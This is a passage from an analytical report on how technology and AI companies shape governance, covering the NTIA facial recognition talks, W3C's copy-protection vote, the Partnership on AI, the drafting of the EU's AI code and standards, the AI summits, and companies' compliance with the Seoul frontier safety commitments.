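NTIA continued without the advocates. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, still expected agreement on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing facial data with outsiders, according to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015). The remaining participants met three more times and finished on 15 June 2016. The resulting text, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, covers the subjects on NetChoice's list but does not call for companies to get consent before scanning a face. Most of its provisions are worded as things companies "are encouraged" to do, and it does not apply to security uses such as catching shoplifters.

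The close match suggests that the industry got roughly the agreement it had wanted a year earlier. This is strong evidence of influence, because the original aim was an enforceable code and the result was optional advice. The evidence of capture is weaker, since consent may not be practical for every use of the technology, and the industry could not have imposed its preference if Congress had already passed a law. Still, this case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's test than most, because the record includes a stated public purpose, a retreat from it and a group of companies that refused to change their position.

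### Copy protection for web video

Critics of the industry can block too, at least in principle. In the six years to 2017, W3C developed Encrypted Media Extensions, which let a browser communicate with the software that unlocks protected films. EFF, then a W3C member, objected because American law can make it illegal to break a digital lock, even for good reasons such as looking for security flaws or adding descriptions for blind viewers.

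EFF offered to drop its objection if W3C's members promised to use these laws only alongside another legal claim. A film studio could still have sued a pirate for breach of copyright, but it could not have sued a researcher who had only broken the lock. According to EFF's resignation letter, W3C's leaders refused, and Berners-Lee overrode every objection. Members then brought the first appeal in W3C's history against a director's decision.

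The appeal led to a vote, in which W3C's members approved the standard by 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. W3C (2017) published it on 18 September. Excluding abstentions, 65% of votes were in favour, but fewer than half of the organisation's 400-odd members took part. EFF resigned, claiming in its letter that many members' representatives had privately called the standard a terrible idea. W3C announced the totals but not how each member voted, so outsiders can't check who supported the standard.

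W3C had serious arguments for approving the standard. Viewers had previously needed separate plug-ins to watch protected films, and the new standard gave browsers more control over security and privacy. It didn't require any website to use copy protection. Most browsers had adopted the technology before the vote, and Netflix would almost certainly have kept using it if W3C had refused.

EFF had little leverage because failure to agree would have left the technology in place, which was close to what the film and browser companies wanted. EFF could only have denied them W3C's approval, and W3C was not willing to let a minority do that. The majority vote prevented a veto, but it did not protect researchers or disabled viewers, who were not voting. A strict consensus rule might have protected them, but it would also have let advertisers block Do Not Track.

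### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI brings technology companies together with campaigners and academics to develop guidance on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in 2016. By 2020, more than half of its 100-odd members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

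Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" and that the Partnership had not changed how its corporate members behaved. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and accepted that the Partnership would never adopt that position.

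Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. Lyons said that companies had taken part in a competition to detect deepfakes and that some members had changed their practices, but declined to name those members. The Partnership had decided not to take a position on facial recognition because it chose its subjects case by case, according to where it could do the most good.

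The reply is reasonable about timing but unconvincing about facial recognition. The Partnership had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, so it was willing to take a position on a controversial technology. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, sold facial recognition. This might explain the Partnership's silence on the subject, but so might ordinary disagreement among a hundred members. The Partnership rarely revealed which members had worked on its papers, so outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

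Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, defends working this closely with industry. Companies fund the Partnership through donations, but non-profits pay nothing, a growing share of the money comes from philanthropy, and the board balances public-interest groups with industry. Many non-profits join because they want to work with companies. Leibowicz worked on the Partnership's projects and so is not neutral, but members are indeed free to campaign elsewhere. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union were pushing for bans on facial recognition while they belonged to the Partnership.

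Access Now didn't get what it wanted even though non-profits held a majority. A majority matters less in a body that publishes only what most of its members can accept, because the companies can keep a subject out by disagreeing about it. Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to the police in June 2020, but they did so during the largest protests in American history.

### When leaving works

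None of the groups that left these bodies got the result they wanted by leaving. Access Now's departure had little visible effect on the Partnership, which had more than 120 partners by 2025. EFF left W3C after the vote, when it had nothing left to bargain with, and gave up its vote on later standards. Both groups may still have been right to leave, because they could spend their limited staff time on courts and legislatures instead.

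The nine privacy advocates had more to bargain with because they left together, before there was a text. They attracted press coverage, and Bedoya could fairly say that what remained was an "industry" process. But they gave up their ability to block. If they had stayed and refused to agree, the companies could not have presented the 2016 recommendations as a consensus of everyone involved. Staying, though, would have meant another year of meetings to prevent a document that few people might have noticed. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) argued that the weak result helped make the case for legislation.

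Leaving puts pressure on a body when the body loses something it needs. The departure of advertising groups hurt Do Not Track because their members would have had to honour the signal. A privacy group that leaves mostly withdraws its endorsement, which matters only if the organisers or the public would think less of the result without it. A credible threat to leave during drafting is therefore more useful than a resignation afterwards. The threat is stronger if the group can turn elsewhere, such as to a legislature that might act.

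For the same reason, a company's threat to leave is more dangerous than a campaigner's. A body that writes rules for a technology can usually finish without its critics, but it may be unable to put the rules into practice without the companies that build the technology. NTIA did at least record the disagreement. Its official page on the talks links to a statement from the groups that left, below the recommendations they had refused to help write.

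## Dependence on companies' expertise in writing AI rules

A governing body may need companies' knowledge as well as their cooperation. This is especially true of AI, because a frontier developer can keep a new model inside the company for months, when nobody else can test it without the developer's help. People writing rules for such models have to rely on the developer for information, and its answers can affect what the rules measure, what the public learns and which terms everyone uses.

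### What only the developer knows

Some of what a developer knows is private, such as what data it used to train a model, how the model performed in internal tests, and what customers do with it. Outside experts can't work these facts out from their expertise alone. The developer's staff also have general expertise, such as how to design a fair test or how attackers break into computer networks, but many people in universities, government institutes and independent testing groups have that too.

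*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven safety tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security problems, watching for customers who make illegal requests, and giving the government a model to test before release. The list is a good guide to who has to do the work, but that doesn't mean the developer should decide how much work is enough. For example, only the developer can hand over an unreleased model, but a government institute may know more about testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

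A rule-making body that needs private facts from companies can easily end up taking their general advice too. Suppose it wants extra safeguards on any model that can solve at least 50 out of 100 hacking tasks. A developer accurately reports that its model solved 35, but it gave the model only one try at each task. With ten tries at each, the model would have solved 60, and a real attacker can try as often as they like.

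The developer hasn't lied, and it may have allowed one try because that was cheaper. But its choice of measure has kept the model below the threshold. An independent security expert could spot the problem if the developer reveals how many tries it allowed.

Companies can also decline to answer questions. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), a paper on the EU's rules for online platforms, draws on interviews about the European Commission's expert groups. In one group, industry representatives attended a meeting and heard what everyone else thought, but would not answer questions from officials or the other experts.

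Dickinson sees this dependence as another reason to avoid special rules for AI, since lawmakers cannot gather enough fast-changing knowledge themselves and the companies that could supply it have a stake in the result. But a judge hearing a claim about harm from an AI model would need many of the same facts. The judge would have the advantage of being able to order the company to disclose them, but only after somebody had been harmed.

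### What policy experts saw in Washington

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of these problems in AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, with experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. Wei, Ezell and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

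| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what others find out | 9 |
| The status of companies' experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
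| Information overload | 1 |

Only one expert mentioned information overload, Wagner's worry that officials would be flooded with information. That expert was referring to the many industry comments on a federal guide to managing AI risks. Experts complained far more often about companies withholding information. One pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Others mentioned secrecy about training data, and companies that claimed to know nothing about working conditions at the firms that prepared their data.

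An AI ethics researcher said that companies, in choosing what to measure, often treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of whether a model was ethical. The researcher thought this left out most of the problem, including AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality.

A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics: "it feels like you're just losing." The staffer also recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They offered "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company. The difficulty is that a committee that ignored such witnesses would also have lost the useful information.

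Despite these complaints, most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern. The experts also proposed 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, so it would have been hard to agree on a definition of the public interest to use in testing for capture.

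The study has some limits. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The counts show how many people considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Industry staff might have described some of the same meetings as ordinary technical advice. The interviews took place almost three years ago and mostly concerned one country.

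### What 249 instances can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that could help companies capture AI regulation, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

That number could easily mislead, because Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and the way they chose their 100 articles would have made it impossible. They took 25 from a collection deliberately limited to articles about regulation and the industry's attempts to shape debate, which researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the first three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To choose these, Birhane and colleagues searched for news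 on AI policy, kept headlines with words such as "regulation", "summit" or "Musk", and then selected the relevant ones by hand.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Estimates of how common lobbying is therefore depend heavily on which articles are chosen.

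The readers also found the categories hard to apply. Two people labelled each article separately before comparing notes:

- For 21 articles, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms.
- For 44, they agreed on at least one mechanism but not on all of them.
- For 35, they had no mechanism in common.

They resolved their differences by discussion and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This probably corrected some oversights, but two other people might have settled on different labels.

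A bigger problem is that many of the mechanisms are not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition. Breaking existing laws and interpreting them in questionable ways were among the most common. A company that violates copyright may deserve a penalty, but the violation doesn't divert a regulator from the public interest. The list is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for measuring capture.

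Birhane and colleagues recorded several arguments against regulation, including that lawmakers do not understand the technology and companies "are better placed to uncover problems". This claim is often true of private facts, since a developer may be the only one who can see that a model has started to misbehave. It is much less convincing as an argument about which problems the law should cover.

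### Companies that cite less

In the American comments that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses did not supply much evidence, which suggests that supplying it is not the main way companies influence policy. The table shows how many citations other commenters made relative to businesses in comments of equal length, so a figure of 2 means twice as many.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
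|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

This complicates the other two studies, because both describe companies as using their command of information to shape policy.

Companies may keep their best evidence to themselves, which would fit what the experts told Wei and colleagues about information management. They may also rely on their reputations and expect officials to believe them without cited sources.

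Trade associations may also supply some of the industry's evidence. They cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that a company writes informally and leaves the legal case to its association. A study that counts companies and associations separately will underestimate how much evidence the industry as a whole supplies.

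A company could also match a civil society group's citations by writing about twice as much, which a large company can easily do. In Tran and colleagues' statistical model, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations.

Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for more than half of all citations to a commenter's own work. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, so heavy self-citation was not limited to industry. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% were preprints, meaning papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, so it is tentative and needs further study.

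Tran and colleagues could not tell whether any of this evidence changed a regulator's mind. Many of the proposals had not led to a rule, and the study did not examine what each source was cited to support. Other research they review found that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate influence on final American rules. If this is also true of AI, then companies are persuading officials by means other than the sources they cite.

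### How the EU drafted its AI code

The EU's record shows in more detail how companies can gain access through their expertise. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A separate code of practice explains how to meet those duties (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*). Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty.

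The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, rather than the companies, to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and chair its four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people from AI developers, businesses that build on AI models, civil society and universities attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the Commission. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025.

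This arrangement avoided the main weakness of the American talks on facial recognition, because no company could block a sentence by refusing to agree to it. But the companies that provide AI models also had separate workshops with the chairs during each round of drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that this gave the companies a large advantage. Nearly 400 organisations were allowed to take part in the drafting. A little over 30 were on the reported list for the workshops, and 15 of those were American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

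The other 350 or so organisations had only the working group meetings and plenaries. Participants submitted questions in advance on an online platform and voted for the ones they liked, and the chairs usually considered the top ten. Participants could respond to a speaker with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat.

The Commission promised a more open process, in which a balanced set of participants would be invited to speak and everyone could put questions to the chairs, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Participants also had two weeks to send written comments on the first draft. Both accounts can be true, because a few people could speak by invitation while everyone else stayed muted.

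But two weeks is not long for a group with one person working on the whole code. Participants also told the campaigners that they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops, so they could not answer the arguments made there. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

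Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as led by civil society. Google was right about the headcount, but one person in a small meeting with a drafter may have more effect than 100 people who can only send emojis.

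### What changed between the drafts

The third draft was weaker than the second in several places that mattered to the companies:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of "systemic risks" that developers had to assess | On a list of risks "for potential consideration" |
| Data obtained from others | Developers carry out "copyright due diligence" | Developers "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
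| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibited | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

The new draft also no longer made outside evaluation the default, according to *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a response from the human rights group WITNESS. In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners objected that the draft had moved the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to an appendix of voluntary measures. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reported that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process in protest at what it called "the exorbitant weight of industry". Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even worse without them.

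The change on discrimination comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. A stated aim of the AI Act is to protect fundamental rights, and the third draft gave those rights less protection. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers to EU governments in which Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk. This evidence is unusually good because lobbying normally leaves no record of who asked for what.

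Even so, it is hard to show that the companies caused the change. Their papers went to governments, and nobody has shown that the independent chairs relied on them. The chairs may also have had a legal reason for the change, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so a lawyer could reasonably have argued for either list.

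Pressure from the American government is another possible cause. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice president warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. Euronews (2025) reported that the American mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter against the code. But news of the letter came out in late April, several weeks after the third draft, so the letter is more likely to have affected the final text than the third draft.

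The final text restored some of what the campaigners wanted. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, welcomed its provisions on rights and copyright but acknowledged that developers had won concessions. This partial reversal weakens the charge of capture and suggests that the public protests in March had some effect, even though the protesters had much less access than the companies.

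### Whether developers needed their own workshops

The European Commission justified the separate workshops by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code. This argument is sensible, because the developers would have to carry out the measures and were the people most likely to notice if one was impossible or prohibitively expensive. An online meeting of 1,000 people is a bad place to work through the details of a security test. One think tank researcher also pointed out to the campaigners that the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

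The argument for relying on companies' expertise is strong when only the companies have the facts. If a draft requires a developer to test every model for a month, the drafters need to know how long testing takes now and what it costs. The argument is weaker for deciding whether discrimination should be on the compulsory list. Civil rights lawyers and academics know at least as much about that as Google does, but they were not present.

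Secrecy is also hard to justify for these workshops. A developer may need to talk to officials in private about a weakness in its model, but it is unlikely to reveal one in front of 30 rivals. Companies could probably have made the same comments with a few civil society groups present, or at least let the organisers summarise them for everyone else. The Commission's first workshops on a later code, about labelling AI-generated content, brought developers together with civil society and academics.

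Copyright is the clearest case in which developers had facts that others needed. Authors often cannot tell whether a company trained a model on their books. Nina George of the European Writers' Council argued that without a list of titles, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies respected their refusal. Developers had that list, and the drafters were deciding how much of it developers should publish. A company that wins a weak disclosure rule keeps its advantage in the next negotiation, because the regulator and the authors will still depend on what it tells them.

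Some of the companies' influence came from the code being voluntary rather than from their expertise, since the code would achieve little if the largest developers refused to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened not to sign unless the text changed a great deal. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". In June 2025 the Commission planned a workshop to persuade companies of the benefits of signing, according to an internal document seen by Euronews. That month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

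A company deciding whether to sign can ask for changes without giving a technical reason. It is therefore important to know whether a meeting was about facts or terms, but outsiders could not tell without minutes.

### The consultants who summarised the comments

The Commission also hired three outside organisations to help run the process. Their tasks included preparing meetings and, according to people involved, reviewing or summarising the written comments that went to the drafters. With hundreds of organisations commenting under a deadline, whoever writes the summaries can strongly influence which objections the drafters notice.

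All three had ties to AI developers. Wavestone, a French consultancy, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while working on the code. The second, Intellera, had been bought by Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is a think tank whose corporate members include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

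Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had complained about the consultants' ties to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said, however, that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, and that it would matter whether the consultants had declared them and what the Commission had done to check.

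Nobody has identified a summary that left out an inconvenient comment, so there is no evidence that the consultants favoured their clients. If the Commission published both the original comments and the summaries, a researcher could easily check by comparing them. ICANN's new code would at least have required consultants in a similar position to name the clients they were working for on the issue.

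CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a broader study, published in August 2026 by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, of the code, the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They argue that large technology companies are helping to implement the rules that are supposed to govern them, which raises the risk of capture. This is a fair description of the code, but some of that involvement is unavoidable because a company has to test its own models whoever writes the rules. The risk is much greater if the company also decides what counts as passing.

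### Standards and delays

Companies have an even larger formal role in Europe's technical standards for AI. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, and standards fill in the details, including how to test a system's accuracy or record what it does. The law presumes that a company following an approved standard meets the requirements that standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing most of these standards.

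*Bias Baked In* (2025), another report by Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 143 members on the committee and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. The figure shows that people with commercial interests do much of the drafting, probably because their employers pay for the time, as at ICANN. It doesn't mean that developers of AI models control the committee. Consultants have many sorts of clients, and companies that buy AI systems often want stricter standards than companies that sell them. National standards bodies also vote on the final texts.

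Relying on companies' expertise is a greater concern for AI rules than for, say, a standard for the shape of a plug, because AI rules involve political questions. An engineer can decide how to measure a system's error rate, but expertise in measurement gives no one special authority to decide how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable.

The standards are also late. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committee was still working on them in 2026. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that some companies might be deliberately slowing down standards bodies. No one else in the study raised this, and the delay could also have more ordinary causes. The committee had about two years to agree on standards for a technology that kept changing, and most of its members had other jobs.

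Companies also do not always gain from delay. If the law takes effect before the standards are ready, they have to work out how to comply without them, which is expensive and risky. They benefit if lawmakers postpone the law instead, so a company that wanted a postponement would have a reason to work slowly. But the committee's missed deadline does not show that any company did.

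## How companies took part in the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the EU's code and standards, the AI summits have no law behind them, so a host government can get only what companies are willing to promise. Executives of leading AI companies have kept attending while the main subject has moved from the dangers of advanced AI to investment and adoption. The change suits the companies, but the host governments and the United States had their own reasons to want it.

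### Four hosts and four agendas

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the summits have no secretariat or standing rules. Each host therefore decides what the meeting is about and whom to invite. Britain focused the Bletchley summit on the risks of the most advanced models. Britain and South Korea kept safety at the centre in Seoul but added innovation and inclusivity. France widened the agenda to include sustainability and AI in the public interest. India concentrated on how developing countries could use AI, under the heading "people, planet and progress".

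| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Mentions of "AI safety" | Main company promise | What critics found missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Four developers would let governments test models before release | Present-day harms, such as those to workers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Safety frameworks for severe risks | Present-day harms again |
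| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | The Seoul frameworks fell due | Clarity on global governance, and enough on national security |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages | Child safety, national security and loss of control |

Most of these counts come from Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. Singh and colleagues count nine countries for Seoul, but the official text, in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists ten. The United States and Britain endorsed every text except the one from Paris, and China endorsed all but the Seoul Declaration.

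Reports differ on how many countries backed the New Delhi declaration because the list kept growing. India's IT minister first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days. Singh and colleagues later counted a few more.

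The attendance figures are a much less reliable measure of participation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 100 participants for Bletchley, over 1,000 for Paris and 600,000 for New Delhi. *The Mirror India Held Up to the World* (2026), a trade commentary by Digital Terminal, puts the New Delhi figure at 500,000. On the opening day, *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India's AI Summit* (Bansal, 2026) reported only about 35,000 registrations.

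India's summit was open to the public and had more than 300 exhibitors, so most visitors probably came for the exhibition. The total of 600,000 may also count someone who came on all five days five times. In either case, very few visitors had any part in the declaration.

### Who got into which room

The first three summits were mostly invitation-only. A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that hosts had consistently kept the second day for private talks between governments and companies, with very few people from civil society. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) reports that academics and civil groups did attend the Seoul summit, along with 20 governments and with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

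France gave outsiders a more formal role through a steering committee and working groups with members from different sectors. Hickok and colleagues found that these bodies varied in their effect and that access to the main summit was restricted. Many researchers and campaigners met at side events instead. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article in the Deccan Herald, claimed that the real discussions in both Britain and France happened at such events. This is not a neutral judgment, because one of the article's examples was a symposium on public participation in AI that the writer's side had helped to organise.

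Being in the room during negotiations matters because ministers can still change the text. A campaigner at a side event may not see it until the negotiations end. Hosts can have good reasons for private talks, but holding them without minutes raises the same doubts as the EU's workshops for developers.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, are the most detailed promises that companies have made at any of the summits. Sixteen companies signed at first:

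- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from elsewhere, Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China)

More companies had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

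In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them. It also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the Paris summit.

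Suppose a company decides that no model may give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon, then finds in testing that its new model can. It adds filters, but testers get round them easily. Under the commitments, the company should hold the model back until it has better protection. It should also tell the public how outsiders, if any, took part in checking the risk.

The text gives companies a lot of discretion, though. Each company sets its own thresholds, although it is supposed to get advice from trusted outsiders such as its home government. It may withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm. It may change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons.

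The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, don't assign anyone to check whether companies keep their promises, and they set no penalty for breaking them. Companies only have to explain "how, if at all" outsiders assess their compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it was often unclear whether companies followed their own frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. For the other companies, campaigners and research groups have done most of the checking by reading what the companies publish.

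### How many companies kept the promise to publish

The simplest promise to check is the one to publish a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of them. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
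| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

By about ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had therefore kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same total and reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a frontier safety policy. The companies that published include most of the best-known developers, so their policies covered a larger share of the most capable models than the 60% rate suggests.

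Publishing a document was only part of what the companies had promised. In February 2025, a few days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one component.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, 2025) is the most thorough study of the documents. It compares the 12 frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have done much better without developing new practices.

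These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which did not require companies to match the nuclear industry. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes. Scoring 780 combinations of company and criterion also involves a lot of judgment, although they published their reasons for each score.

Some of the detailed results are relevant to the Seoul commitments, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. A company can keep its promise to publish a framework like this without saying what it will do.

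Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. This is a more direct breach, because the Seoul text required companies to explain such changes publicly.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the developer's description of a model and its safety tests. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later. In August, UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI organised. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported 60 signatories, but PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63.

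In their letter, the parliamentarians relied on the promise to explain how outsiders had assessed a model. The short model card contained no substantive detail about outside tests, and Google had refused to tell journalists whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part. The parliamentarians also argued that calling a model "experimental" did not excuse Google, because anyone on the internet could use it.

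Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outsiders tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. This answered part of the complaint, but five months late, and Google did not specify whether the institute had tested the model before the public could use it. Google could also correctly argue that the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, but a report published after millions of people have started using a model does little to help anyone decide whether its release is safe.

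Nolan reported that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model "not a frontier model", given that the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company can sometimes avoid them by deciding that a model does not qualify.

### Anthropic's change of policy

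The strongest promise in the Seoul text is to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic, the company with the highest-scoring framework, had made its own version of this promise, describing its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate protection. It withdrew that promise in a revised policy announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), three days after the New Delhi declaration came out.

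In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain why the company changed its policy. If Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on, it would fall behind and less careful companies would take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic now presents some of its former commitments as recommendations for the whole industry.

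Williams and Freund disliked the change to Anthropic's policy at first but came to view it more favourably. The old policy had an escape clause that applied if competitors were less careful, so the pause was never unconditional. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic also mostly judges its own progress.

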